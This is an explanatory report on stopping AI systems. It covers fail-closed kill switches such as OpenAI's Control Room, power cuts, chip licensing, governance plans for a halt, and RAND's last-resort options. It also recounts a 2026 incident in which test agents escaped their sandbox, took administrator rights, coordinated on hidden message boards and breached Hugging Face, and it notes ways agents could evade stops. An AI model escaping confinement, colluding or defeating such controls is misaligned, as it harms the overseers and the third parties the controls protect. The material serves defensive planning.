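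Noticing a problem can also take longer than 15 minutes. For frontier training runs, an AI reviewer checks an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. An agent may work for a long time before reaching either point. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Frequent checks would therefore prevent more harm than a faster stop, at least until monitoring systems stop most dangerous jobs automatically.

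Some incidents move more slowly. OpenAI's newer monitoring would have given a day or more of warning before the Hugging Face breach, so 35 seconds would have made no difference.

### What happens when the switch breaks

Control Room is fail-closed, so jobs stop if the service stops working. The engines refuse all requests until the service recovers, whether the cause is a fault or an attack. Railway air brakes use the same principle. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train.

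The price is lost work. Suppose a fail-closed control service works 99.9% of the time, which sounds very reliable. A year has 8,760 hours, so the service would stop all output for

0.001 × 8,760 ≈ 8.8 hours a year.

| Hypothetical share of the time the service works | Output stopped each year |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3.7 days |
| 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | 5 minutes |

Engineers can reduce these losses by running two copies of the service and letting the engines get permission from either. If each copy works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both would be down for only about 32 seconds a year. But each stop order then has to reach both copies, because a copy that misses it will go on authorising the job. The engines could avoid this by requiring permission from both copies, but then a failure of either one would stop all output, for a total of about 17.5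 hours a year.

With a fail-open design, jobs would carry on during the 8.8 hours but nobody could stop them. This might be acceptable if faults came at random and emergencies were rare, but the July incident shows why operators should not rely on that. OpenAI found that heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July. Agents that overloaded a fail-open control service in this way would disable the off switch just when they were behaving abnormally, whereas overloading a fail-closed service would cut off their own output.

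Fail-closed control suits research better than public services. A laboratory loses money and time if it goes a day without experiments, but a hospital that relies on a model may need it every minute. OpenAI was already using fail-closed operation for research on frontier models when it announced Control Room, and The Insider reports that the company planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI's public services don't use Control Room. They run on more centralised systems, and staff already have other tools for taking models down.

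### What a stopped job can still do

A stop in Control Room cuts off the model's output but does not stop the job's code. If the agent has already written a script to copy 500 files, the script can finish copying them without the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying research process may continue after Control Room withdraws its authorisation.

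Blocking a model's output can leave the code around it running. For most research jobs this hardly matters, because the code does little without new output. But if the model is an agent that can write programs or schedule tasks, staff also need to end the programs the job started, revoke its credentials and check for tasks set to run later. Blocking the output first is still sensible, because the agent then can't respond to the rest of the clean-up.

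The stop also applies to only one job, while the same model may be running in many others. If a group of agents had spread across 50 jobs, staff would have to identify all 50 or stop the model everywhere. An agent might get around the stop if it could start a job with a new identifier or use another job's. Requiring an approved safety case for each agent job makes this harder, provided the software checks that the case belongs to that job.

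Someone could also run a model without Control Room. According to The Insider, OpenAI constantly checks for this. Those checks can cover only machines the company knows about, and copies of the weights on other people's hardware are a separate problem.

### Cutting the power

Pulling the plug on an AI as a last resort is harder than people often suppose. Disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid does not switch off its computers, because designers have spent decades making sure they keep running when the grid fails. Batteries take over immediately and usually last for several minutes. Diesel generators start within that time and can run for as long as they have fuel.

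Many computer rooms also have an emergency power-off control, often a covered button near the exit. It disconnects the equipment from both the grid and the batteries. Designers include it mainly to protect people during a fire or an electrical accident. Some operators dislike these buttons because pressing one by mistake shuts down the whole room.

The button works almost instantly, but every program in the room loses whatever it held in memory, and files that were being written may be damaged. Other customers who share the room may lose their services too. The weights survive on disk. When power returns, the software that manages the machines may automatically restart the jobs it was running before, so staff have to cancel the dangerous job before they restore power.

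Companies also spread important services over several sites, so that others can take over when one fails. This process, called failover, can defeat a local power cut. Suppose a developer runs a model at five equally large sites, each using 70% of its capacity. If staff switch off one site, the other four need to use

5 × 70% ÷ 4 = 87.5%

of their capacity to do all the work. Customers would notice little, and a misbehaving agent might continue from another city. After staff switched off a second site, the remaining three would need 117% of their capacity, so some requests would fail, but most would still get through. Only a power cut at all five sites would stop the model completely.

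Switching off individual servers is more precise. Most servers contain a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets staff turn the machine off remotely even when its main software has crashed. Developers can connect these controllers through a network that agents cannot access. Staff still need an accurate list of which servers run the model, and they must turn off failover first.

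Cutting power is therefore most useful as a backup to a software switch. It works when the software has failed or an attacker has taken control of it, but it needs people or working controllers at every site, and it also stops a lot of harmless work.

### The case for stops in hardware

In September 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued for building safety features into AI hardware, including kill switches that could act in real time. His reason for wanting them gave TechRadar's article its title, *'The models are really devious'*. He also called for ways to detect early signs of bad behaviour and for companies to cooperate on reliability and trust. *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (Gülen, 2025) reports that he connected safety with wider changes in data centres, where single racks of computers were beginning to draw a megawatt of power.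 He thought engineers should reconsider safety and networking together with chip design.

The argument for a hardware stop is that every software switch depends on other software. Control Room needs working engines, an uncorrupted record of jobs and a network between them. An AI that broke into those systems might keep itself running while staff's screens showed that it had stopped. A circuit that cuts power to the chips would not depend on them.

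But a chip has little information about what its calculations are for. It can measure its temperature, power use and traffic with other chips, but these don't show whether a model is helping a customer or planning a break-in. People or monitoring software would therefore have to trigger a hardware stop, and an AI that deceived them would not need to defeat the circuit. The circuit would also stop every job on the chip. If its design contained a mistake, engineers might have to replace the hardware, whereas they can correct software in a day.

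Hardware stops make sense as a backup in case other switches fail, but they do not replace those switches. Control Room, which OpenAI announced fourteen months after Ho's remarks, works at the software level. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep running are mainly a way to control hardware that belongs to someone else.

### The British advice on agents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on 20 August 2026 for organisations that build or operate AI agents. In an NCSC statement responding to that summer's incidents, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned that "detection alone after the fact" would not be enough.

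Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports advice that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately if it detects an incident or someone reports one. This may involve restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the systems that run the model.

That last measure is especially useful to customers. The business that uses an invoice agent can't stop the model at the developer's data centre, but it can block its own connection to that data centre. The agent then receives no further output from the model, much as a job receives none when Control Room refuses its requests. The customer can do this without the developer's help and without interrupting the service for anyone else.

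Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes several measures that would make such a stop more reliable:

- Each agent should have its own identity, so that staff can block it without also blocking people or other agents.
- Credentials should be short-lived and cover only what the task requires.
- Network connections should be closed by default, with exceptions for those the agent needs.
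- The agent, its supporting systems and the model should run separately where possible.
- A named person should be responsible for the agent, with live monitoring and the ability to intervene.

The NCSC does not want organisations to rely only on safeguards built into the model, since these can fail. It also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. Separating an agent from the system that can stop it helps because an agent that compromises its own environment must still cross another barrier to reach that system.

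Under earlier NCSC guidance, an organisation should settle who owns an agent, who monitors it and who can stop it before deploying it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the condition that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. This is a deployment gate, and the ability to stop the agent is one of its conditions.

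Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx compares deploying an agent to taking on a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. He told Professional Security that someone must be able to stop the agent "without a meeting". Small companies may find this difficult, since they would need a person with the right authority on call at all hours. A company that can't arrange this could run the agent only during office hours, or limit it overnight to actions that can do little harm.

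The NCSC plans to replace the interim August advice with formal guidance. Until then, each organisation has to decide how many seconds or minutes "immediately" means and find out whether it can meet that limit.

### Drills and independent tests

One successful drill does not prove much. If a switch fails at a rate *f*, the chance that it works in all of *n* independent drills is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

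*f* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 30 drills without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the switch fails less than about one time in ten. To bring that limit down to one in a hundred, it would need about 300 drills without a failure.

A switch that stops one job is easy to test many times. Staff could start a harmless job every ten minutes, stop it automatically and measure the delay, which would give them 300 results in just over two days. Testing an emergency power-off 300 times would take 25 years at one drill a month, and each drill would interrupt everything in the room. The switches that stop the most will therefore always have the weakest evidence that they work, unless developers test their parts separately or try them in a small data centre built for the purpose.

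A useful drill also has to resemble a real emergency. Testers could try the switch when the system is busiest, or disconnect the control service while jobs are running. They should include a job whose model is partway through a very long answer, and another that has started programs of its own. Afterwards they should check the machines themselves for activity, because a control panel may wrongly show a job as stopped. Unannounced drills at night would show whether the person on call answers and knows what to do.

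OpenAI tests its monitoring on recordings of past incidents and on simulated attacks, and audits current activity, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). These tests show whether the company would notice a problem, but outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how well the stop works. CIOL points out that OpenAI has not released independent results on how Control Room performs under different conditions. The company has also not disclosed how often it has used the system to stop jobs, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

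The figure of 35 seconds is plausible, because a cache with fixed expiry times gives a predictable maximum. But an outside test could check whether the figure still holds when part of the network fails, and whether the engines refuse requests when someone disables the service. The number of false alarms also matters, because staff will be tempted to make the monitoring less sensitive if most automatic stops are unnecessary.

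There are few established ways to commission such a test. CREST, a non-profit that accredits cybersecurity companies, has introduced a standard for firms that test the security of AI systems. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, said that offering these tests and being able to carry them out well "are two different things". The standard should help buyers find competent testers, but a developer would still have to give the testers access to the switch and ask them to try to defeat it.

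### Protecting the switch from attack

An off switch is an attractive target because it controls so much. Someone might disable it to keep a dangerous job running, or trigger it to shut down a competitor. The attacker could be a foreign government, a dismissed employee or an AI agent.

The July incident suggests how an agent might do this. In a log that OpenAI published, an agent noticed that it could read Artifactory's list of users and considered creating an administrator account. Artifactory only stored software, but an agent that gained administrator rights over a control service might be able to remove the mark that stopped its own job.

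A fail-closed design gives an agent no reason to crash the service, but it lets a saboteur halt all of a company's frontier research by crashing that one service. Running copies in several places reduces this risk but introduces the coordination problem described above.

The most important protection is to keep the switch separate from the systems it controls. Agents should have no credentials for the control service beyond what they need to register a job and request output. The service should run on its own machines and keep an unalterable record of every order. Staff could also digitally sign their orders, so that an attacker who gets into the network can't forge them.

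Developers can make stopping a job easier than restarting it. One staff member could have the power to stop a job, while restarting it would require two people who have looked into the cause of the stop. A false stop would then waste some time, but an attacker who had taken over one account could not restart a dangerous job. A false stop does much more harm when the public depends on the model, so it would be reasonable to require a second person for the widest stops, as long as both people can be reached within minutes.

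Staff may weaken the switch themselves. If a fail-closed control service keeps interrupting important work, engineers will want an emergency bypass, which an attacker or agent could also find and use. A developer can avoid much of this pressure by making the service reliable before extending it to every job. If a bypass is unavoidable, it should expire after a few minutes and alert someone outside the team that used it.

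## Can a system be stopped once copies run elsewhere?

However well a developer protects its switch, the switch reaches only machines that the developer controls. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI failures could spread, identify three assumptions behind the idea that people can simply switch a dangerous system off:

- they notice the danger in time
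- the danger is confined to parts they can reach
- stopping those parts does not create a greater hazard.

All three can hold for a model on known machines, and switching it off is then a practical safeguard. Each becomes doubtful once copies run on other people's machines.

Noticing is harder because a developer can monitor only what passes through its own data centres. Even when people notice an attack, they may not know that AI agents are behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need, since a government that blames another country for an attack by AI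 agents will try to stop the wrong thing.

The greater hazard is dependence, which makes stopping a system disruptive. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping fallback systems and staff who still know how to do the work. When copies run in many organisations, the organisation that suffers the disruption may also not be the one in danger. For example, a hospital in Lyon might have to switch off its assistant because another organisation's copy was attacking banks in Singapore.

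### Weights that anyone can download

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop every copy. It can take down the download page, but existing copies keep working. The filters and monitoring that a developer runs around a closed model don't come with the weights, and users can train the model further so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

Businesses have good reasons to want such models. In October 2026 Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released open models that companies can run on their own servers, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports, and the accounting firm EY was already adapting Nvidia's models to financial documents. If the invoice agent ran on a model like this, its owner could stop it by switching off their own server, without asking the developer. Each owner would have more control over their own copy than with a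 closed model, but nobody could stop all the owners' copies at once.

Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, said in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) that "there will be no shut-off button" for open models on hobbyists' hardware. Each hobbyist can still shut off their own copy, but no one else can. The host, Spencer Greenberg, pointed out that a dangerous technology would still be dangerous if 90% of companies had a shut-off button and the other 10% did not.

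How much this matters now depends on how capable the downloadable, or open-weight, models are. Researchers usually measure how far they lag behind closed models by checking when closed models first reached an open-weight model's current score. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures for individual models in December. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports a longer lag in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports one on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

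| What researchers compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Best open-weight models on general capability, average | 4 months |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3 on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models on furniture assembly | About 7 months |

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn 93 days into about six months. It also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often use open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly.

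The lag could also grow. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The US government has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and American developers have improved their defences against distillation.

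Even a nine-month lag is short. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. If the lag in that field stays at six to seven months, someone could publish a model with similar abilities by March or April 2027. With a nine-month lag, that could happen by June. This is a rough extrapolation, since an index score is not the same as a Critical rating, and a developer might decide not to publish such a model. GLM-5.3 already scores about as well as the closed models of early 2026, when OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity.

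A developer that shuts down or restricts a dangerous model therefore delays the danger by months. The delay is valuable if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the next open model will be able to find. But any gate on the open model itself has to come before publication, because a regulator cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

### Stolen weights

A thief gets the same file, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that AI projects fell far short of the security needed to keep out a determined state. They also consider the case where a model copies its own weights to outside machines.

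How long would the theft take? A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a file of one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits per second, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten million bits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days, which gives staff a much better chance of noticing.

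Once the file is outside, it is hard to find. Aguirre's cap on training relies on inspectors being able to spot a cluster of 100,000 chips, but running a model takes far fewer. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold our trillion weights, and they fit into two ordinary servers. A stolen model still won't fit on a household computer or a phone, so most of the places where it could run well belong to companies that keep accounts and pay electricity bills.

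Barnett and Scher therefore suggest measures governments could prepare in advance. Companies that rent out computing power could be required to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Watermarks in a model's output, or software that recognises AI-written text, could help to trace an escaped copy. Barnett and Scher compare the problem to computer worms, programs that spread by copying themselves between machines. Because some copies might escape detection, they also want to protect likely targets, for instance by screening for dangerous pathogens. These measures would not shut down a copy themselves, but some could help the people able to do so find it.

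### What an agent leaves behind

Stopping every copy of a model may not stop what it began. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in. That process can include people and other programs that have already acted on the model's output.

Suppose the invoice agent has been paying a fraudster for three days when its owner ends the session and blocks the model.

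| What the agent did | What happens after the stop | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Paid 40 false invoices | The money stays with the fraudster | The banks, if they can freeze or recall it |
| Set up a weekly payment | The next payment goes out on schedule | The owner, at the bank |
| Installed a script that approves new suppliers | The script keeps approving them | The owner's engineers |
| Told a supplier's agent to ship goods | The supplier's agent continues with the order | The supplier |
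| Emailed staff new bank details | Staff use them for their own payments | The staff, once someone tells them |

The owner directly controls only the script and the weekly payment. For everything else, the owner has to ask somebody, and first has to know what to ask for. Stopping the agent therefore depends as much on a complete record of its actions, kept where the agent can't change it, as on the switch.

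When agents give work to other agents, the number of tasks can grow after the original one has stopped. Say that 100 tasks are under way at that moment, and that each task sets off *r* more on average. If *r* is below 1, the number of further tasks will be about

100 × *r* ÷ (1 − *r*).

With an *r* of 0.5, the process dies out after about 100 more tasks, and with an *r* of 0.9, after about 900. If *r* is 1 or more, the process doesn't tend to die out, and people have to interrupt it at other points. An organisation can lower *r* beforehand by requiring a person's approval before its agents accept work from outside, or by limiting how many other tasks each task can start. Both measures work even if nobody has identified the original agent.

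Sienicki and Sienicki note that spare capacity can keep an essential service running during a shutdown, but that extra copies of the dangerous process make it harder to interrupt. If the model itself is the problem, a backup that runs the same model gives no protection.

### Chips that need permission to run

If people can't find every copy of a model, they might control the chips that it has to run on. Aguirre describes chips that work only with a licence that they must keep renewing. He calls the party that grants the licences the governor. By default this would be the company that sold the chips, but it could be a public body. GovAI, the Center for a New American Security and RAND have proposed related features, the last two mainly to enforce American export controls.

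The method uses the same kind of security as a phone that its owner can lock after a theft. Each chip contains a secret number, its private key, which nobody can read out and which it uses to sign messages. A renewal could go as follows:

1. The chip sends the governor a signed request, along with a report of how much it has computed.
2. The governor checks the signature and decides whether this chip may continue.
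3. If so, the governor returns a signed licence for a limited period or a limited number of operations.
4. The chip checks the governor's signature and keeps running until the licence runs out.
5. Without a new licence, it stops.

The governor only has to withhold the next licence to stop a chip. No order has to reach the machine, so an AI or a thief gains nothing by cutting the connection. The design is fail-closed, like OpenAI's Control Room, but it would also work on machines that belong to someone else.

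With one-hour licences, a stop takes at most an hour. As with Control Room's temporary permissions, the average is half the maximum, or 30 minutes. A large model would usually stop sooner, because it needs several chips at once. If it runs on eight chips whose licences expire at random times, the first licence will expire after about 7 minutes on average (60 ÷ 9), and the model can't continue unless a spare chip takes over.

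A chip can keep running until its licence expires, so shorter licences allow it to be stopped sooner. They also make the service more fragile, because an outage at the governor that lasts the full length of a licence would stop every chip.

| Length of licence | Longest delay, and outage that stops every chip | Renewals for a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute | 16,667 a second |
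| 1 hour | 1 hour | 278 a second |
| 1 day | 1 day | 12 a second |
| 30 days | 30 days | 1 every 2.6 seconds |

A licence for a fixed number of operations is less suitable for emergencies. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a licence for one hour at full speed would cover about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A thief could make that licence last ten hours by running the chip at a tenth of its speed.

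The governor also has to know which chips to stop. Aguirre describes several features that would help. Each chip could have a list of other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also prove roughly where it is by quickly answering a signed message. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the station that sent the message. Several stations together can narrow down the location.

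None of these features shows which model a chip is running. If the governor can't identify the model, it will either miss some copies or stop a lot of harmless work. With another of Aguirre's features, the chip could produce a signed record of the code and data used in a training run, but a thief would be unlikely to provide that record.

### Who signs the licence?

Whoever can withhold licences has power over everyone who depends on AI. Aguirre suggests dividing that power among several governors, so that chips accept a licence only if at least *N* of the *M* governors have signed it. Stopping the chips would then require at least *M* − *N* + 1 governors to refuse, leaving fewer than *N* to sign.

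| Signatures required | Governors who can keep the chips running | Governors who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Any 1 | All 5 |
| 3 of 5 | Any 3 | Any 3 |
| 4 of 5 | Any 4 | Any 2 |
| 5 of 5 | All 5 | Any 1 |

If the five governors were the United States, China, the European Union, India and an international agency, a rule of five out of five would let each halt AI everywhere on its own. This is the safest rule if the main fear is a dangerous system that some governments want to keep, but the worst if it is blackmail. It is also the least reliable. If each governor's service independently works 99% of the time, all five work at the same time only 95% of the time, whereas at least three work 99.999% of the time.

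The signatures also protect against key theft. If three of five governors must sign, someone who wanted to keep a forbidden cluster running would have to steal three keys.

### Why the chips may not obey

The most immediate difficulty is the chips that companies already own. Aguirre thinks the relevant chips contain the hardware needed for a first version, which manufacturers could activate through software updates, but that a robust system needs new generations of chips. Owners who want to escape control can decline the update. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and every new chip needs a licence, only an eighth of the stock would be free of control after three years. That would greatly help a cap on large training runs, but it would do much less to stop a stolen model that needs 13 chips, because there would be almost as many old chips as before.

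Tampering is a bigger threat here than with phones. Aguirre notes that phone security features have generally held up well. But a phone thief wants to resell one device, whereas a government with 100,000 chips could pay a laboratory to spend months breaking the lock. Barnett and Scher want research into casings that show when someone has opened them, or that prevent it. Inspections would also be needed, because a broken seal is useless if nobody looks at it. They add that each country will want to be sure the lock gives the others no hidden way in.

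Aguirre concedes that a fixed limit will apply to increasingly ordinary machines as hardware gets cheaper. By one estimate, the cost of a given level of computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year. If that continues, hardware that costs $1 million today will cost about $168,000 in five years (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). He also expects objections about privacy and surveillance. He answers that governors need only measure how much a chip computes, without access to the data or the model, and that the public could inspect the software.

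Nvidia, which would have to build the lock into most of the chips concerned, has publicly opposed it. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that off switches built into chips would be a gift to hackers and would damage trust in American technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing the lock, since foreign customers may not want chips that someone in the United States can disable. But Reber's security argument still has force, because a single flaw in the licensing system could let an attacker stop hospitals and laboratories worldwide, and hardware is harder to fix than software. Requiring several signatures reduces the danger from a stolen key but doesn't protect against a flaw in the chip.

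The parts of this technology exist, and companies use some of them. Apple can lock a stolen device remotely, and IBM and Intel sell processors with capabilities that customers pay to unlock later. But no worldwide system yet stops AI chips when a licence lapses. In 2026, American officials tightened the rules for data centres to keep Chinese developers from renting advanced chips in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. If officials had been able to withhold licences from the chips themselves, they would have had less need to rely on the companies that rent them out.

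### MIRI's plan for a halt

Control of chips would be one part of the worldwide Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose. The US government, a coalition of countries or the United Nations Security Council might be in charge of the switch, which would have several levels. A low level might restrict only the models that could help terrorists, and the highest would stop frontier training and the further training and use of existing models.

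Its components follow from what the authority would need to do:

- **Find the hardware.** Governments need to know where the large data centres and chip factories are, and how many chips they could not locate quickly.
- **Control its use.** They need ways to monitor chips, and to forbid some activities while allowing others.
- **Protect what already exists.** Developers have to secure both the weights of their models and their unpublished methods, which could let someone else train a powerful model with less hardware.
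- **Decide and give orders.** Each country needs a chain of command for shutting down training or use, and an agreed view of when to do so.
- **Respond to violations.** Countries need an agreement on what happens after a suspected breach, and private channels to stop a false alarm from becoming a conflict.

Barnett and Scher divide a halt into three stages. The first is responding to any emergency an AI system is causing. The second is a short-term pause of months or years, which gives governments time to build what a longer one requires. The third is a moratorium that could last decades. The United States might begin alone and use its lead over other countries to negotiate, but Barnett and Scher don't expect a halt in one country to be stable for long. If the American lead is small, China would have to stop at the same time.

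To verify compliance, inspectors could count the chips at declared sites, monitor what enters and leaves, and use the chips themselves to track where they are. Without access to the computers, they could measure a data centre's power use or restrict the connections between its chips, since training a large model requires very fast connections. With more access, they could use software to classify the work a cluster does. If any of these checks raised suspicion, inspectors would move to more expensive and more reliable ones, such as visiting the site or examining its logs.

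No inspection system finds everything, so it matters how long a cheat would need to complete a training run, which Barnett and Scher call the breakout time. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes 116 days on 100,000 H100 chips, would take about 1,160 days on a hidden cluster of 10,000, giving inspectors more than three years to find it. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cheat who started two years later would need only about 129 days. Barnett and Scher list whether the halt would slow this progress as an open question. It might, because researchers need computing power to test new methods.

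This question is one of about 400 in the agenda, which acknowledges that plans for the Off Switch lack a detailed design and that persuading the main decision-makers to build it is the hardest part. The agenda leaves open how far AI can spread before a halt becomes impossible, and how to enforce one if dangerous AI can run on gaming computers. Some AI chips may be in military facilities, where no government wants foreign inspectors. Developers may also learn to train a model across many small sites. The Off Switch would itself need protection from people who want to seize power and from an AI that might use it to shut down other AI systems.

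Countries have used treaties to ban biological weapons and phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which offers limited encouragement. Barnett and Scher admit that neither case is a close match, because AI will probably become extremely useful before it reaches the point where they think development has to stop, and because the same chips have both harmless and dangerous uses.

Open-weight models are the most serious gap in the plan. A halt could prevent anyone from training a better model, but it would not remove the ones people have already downloaded. If those are dangerous, governments would have to control much smaller amounts of computing power, which would intrude far more on ordinary business. Open-weight models lag closed ones by four to nine months, so governments have roughly that long after seeing a dangerous ability in a closed model to contain it by halting development.

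### Last resorts against a rogue AI

Suppose the earlier safeguards come too late, and an AI that threatens humanity has spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three responses that the United States might in theory carry out quickly and alone.

The most violent is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can create damaging voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak, the field reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But the field is that strong only over a small area, and a metal building without windows reduces it tenfold. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion is realistic. The Earth has some 150 million square kilometres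 of land, so covering just a tenth of it would take

15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

The nuclear explosions would have to be spread out over time, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one. Nobody can know without trying it how much equipment they would destroy. Data centres may be better shielded than the power grid, in which case people could lose their electricity while the AI restored itself from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option, and that cutting the power would probably be better where people know which data centres to target.

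Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

| Method | What helps | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that large networks announce to each other | The main networks carry traffic for nearly everyone | Most of these networks are probably outside the United States, and an AI might set up other routes |
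| Shut down the root servers of DNS, the internet's address system | 9 of the 12 organisations that run them have headquarters on US territory | Other computers keep copies of the addresses for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly |
| Disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | The 10 to 20 largest exchange points carry much of the traffic | More than 1,000 exchange points, 600 active or planned cables, private links and satellites |

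The attack on DNS is the most practical of the three for the United States, but it would probably hurt people more than the AI, because DNS exists for people, who find names easier to remember than numbers. Any shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks, traffic control and the armed forces. It would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise this without the internet.

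The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. One kind of program, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the pulse or the internet shutdown, and they would do less damage to infrastructure, but nobody has built them. A hunter with strict limits might lose to a rogue AI that has none, but removing those limits might turn the hunter into a second rogue AI. The hunter would have one advantage, because its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

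The vermin would ideally have an off switch too, so people could remove them afterwards. Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

These verdicts apply to an extreme case, in which an AI has spread worldwide and can survive without human maintenance. Vermeer leaves out local measures such as isolating networks or cutting power to particular data centres. A stolen model on two rented servers is much easier to stop, because the owner of the servers can shut it down quickly once told about it. Vermeer also admits that his study is preliminary. Still, he lists what would have to be true for each option to work, and those conditions are hard enough to meet that no government should count on any of the options.

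He concludes that prevention matters more if there is no reliable cure. He also concludes that countries should plan their response together before a crisis, because he ruled out any response that needed long negotiations once the crisis had begun. With agreements already in place, many countries could each shut down their own data centres and networks where necessary, which would do far less harm than one country trying to shut them down worldwide.

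## What happened when models had to be stopped in 2026?

Developers stopped or withdrew frontier models several times in 2026, though nobody has had to try the last resorts in RAND's study. The best-documented case is from July, when agents OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their sandbox through flaws in Artifactory, the shared store of software packages, and broke into Hugging Face's servers.

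Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI noticed and stopped the agents comes from OpenAI, whose *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives many of the times to the minute. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and took no payment. They did not examine OpenAI's response, so they did not check the timings below.

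### Warnings before the breach

The trouble began in training on 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. By 26 May, agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of this internet access and saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next incident were not aware of the message board or its significance.

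On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit software flaws, and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before the alert, and they kept using them until 4 July, when their heavy traffic brought the service down.

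The next day responders discovered the administrator access and took Artifactory offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the route the agents had used, and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The rebuild had erased the messages on the board, but the model behind most of the activity had trained while the board existed, and its agents soon made a new board out of folder names.

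The decision of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the breach, which was still two weeks away. It was a harder decision than it looks now, because a hacking test sets off security alarms even when it works as intended, and responders had a harmless explanation. But they knew that the agents were talking to each other, which the test did not call for. OpenAI accepts that it should have acted sooner on some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

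### What Hugging Face could stop

The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from one program on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

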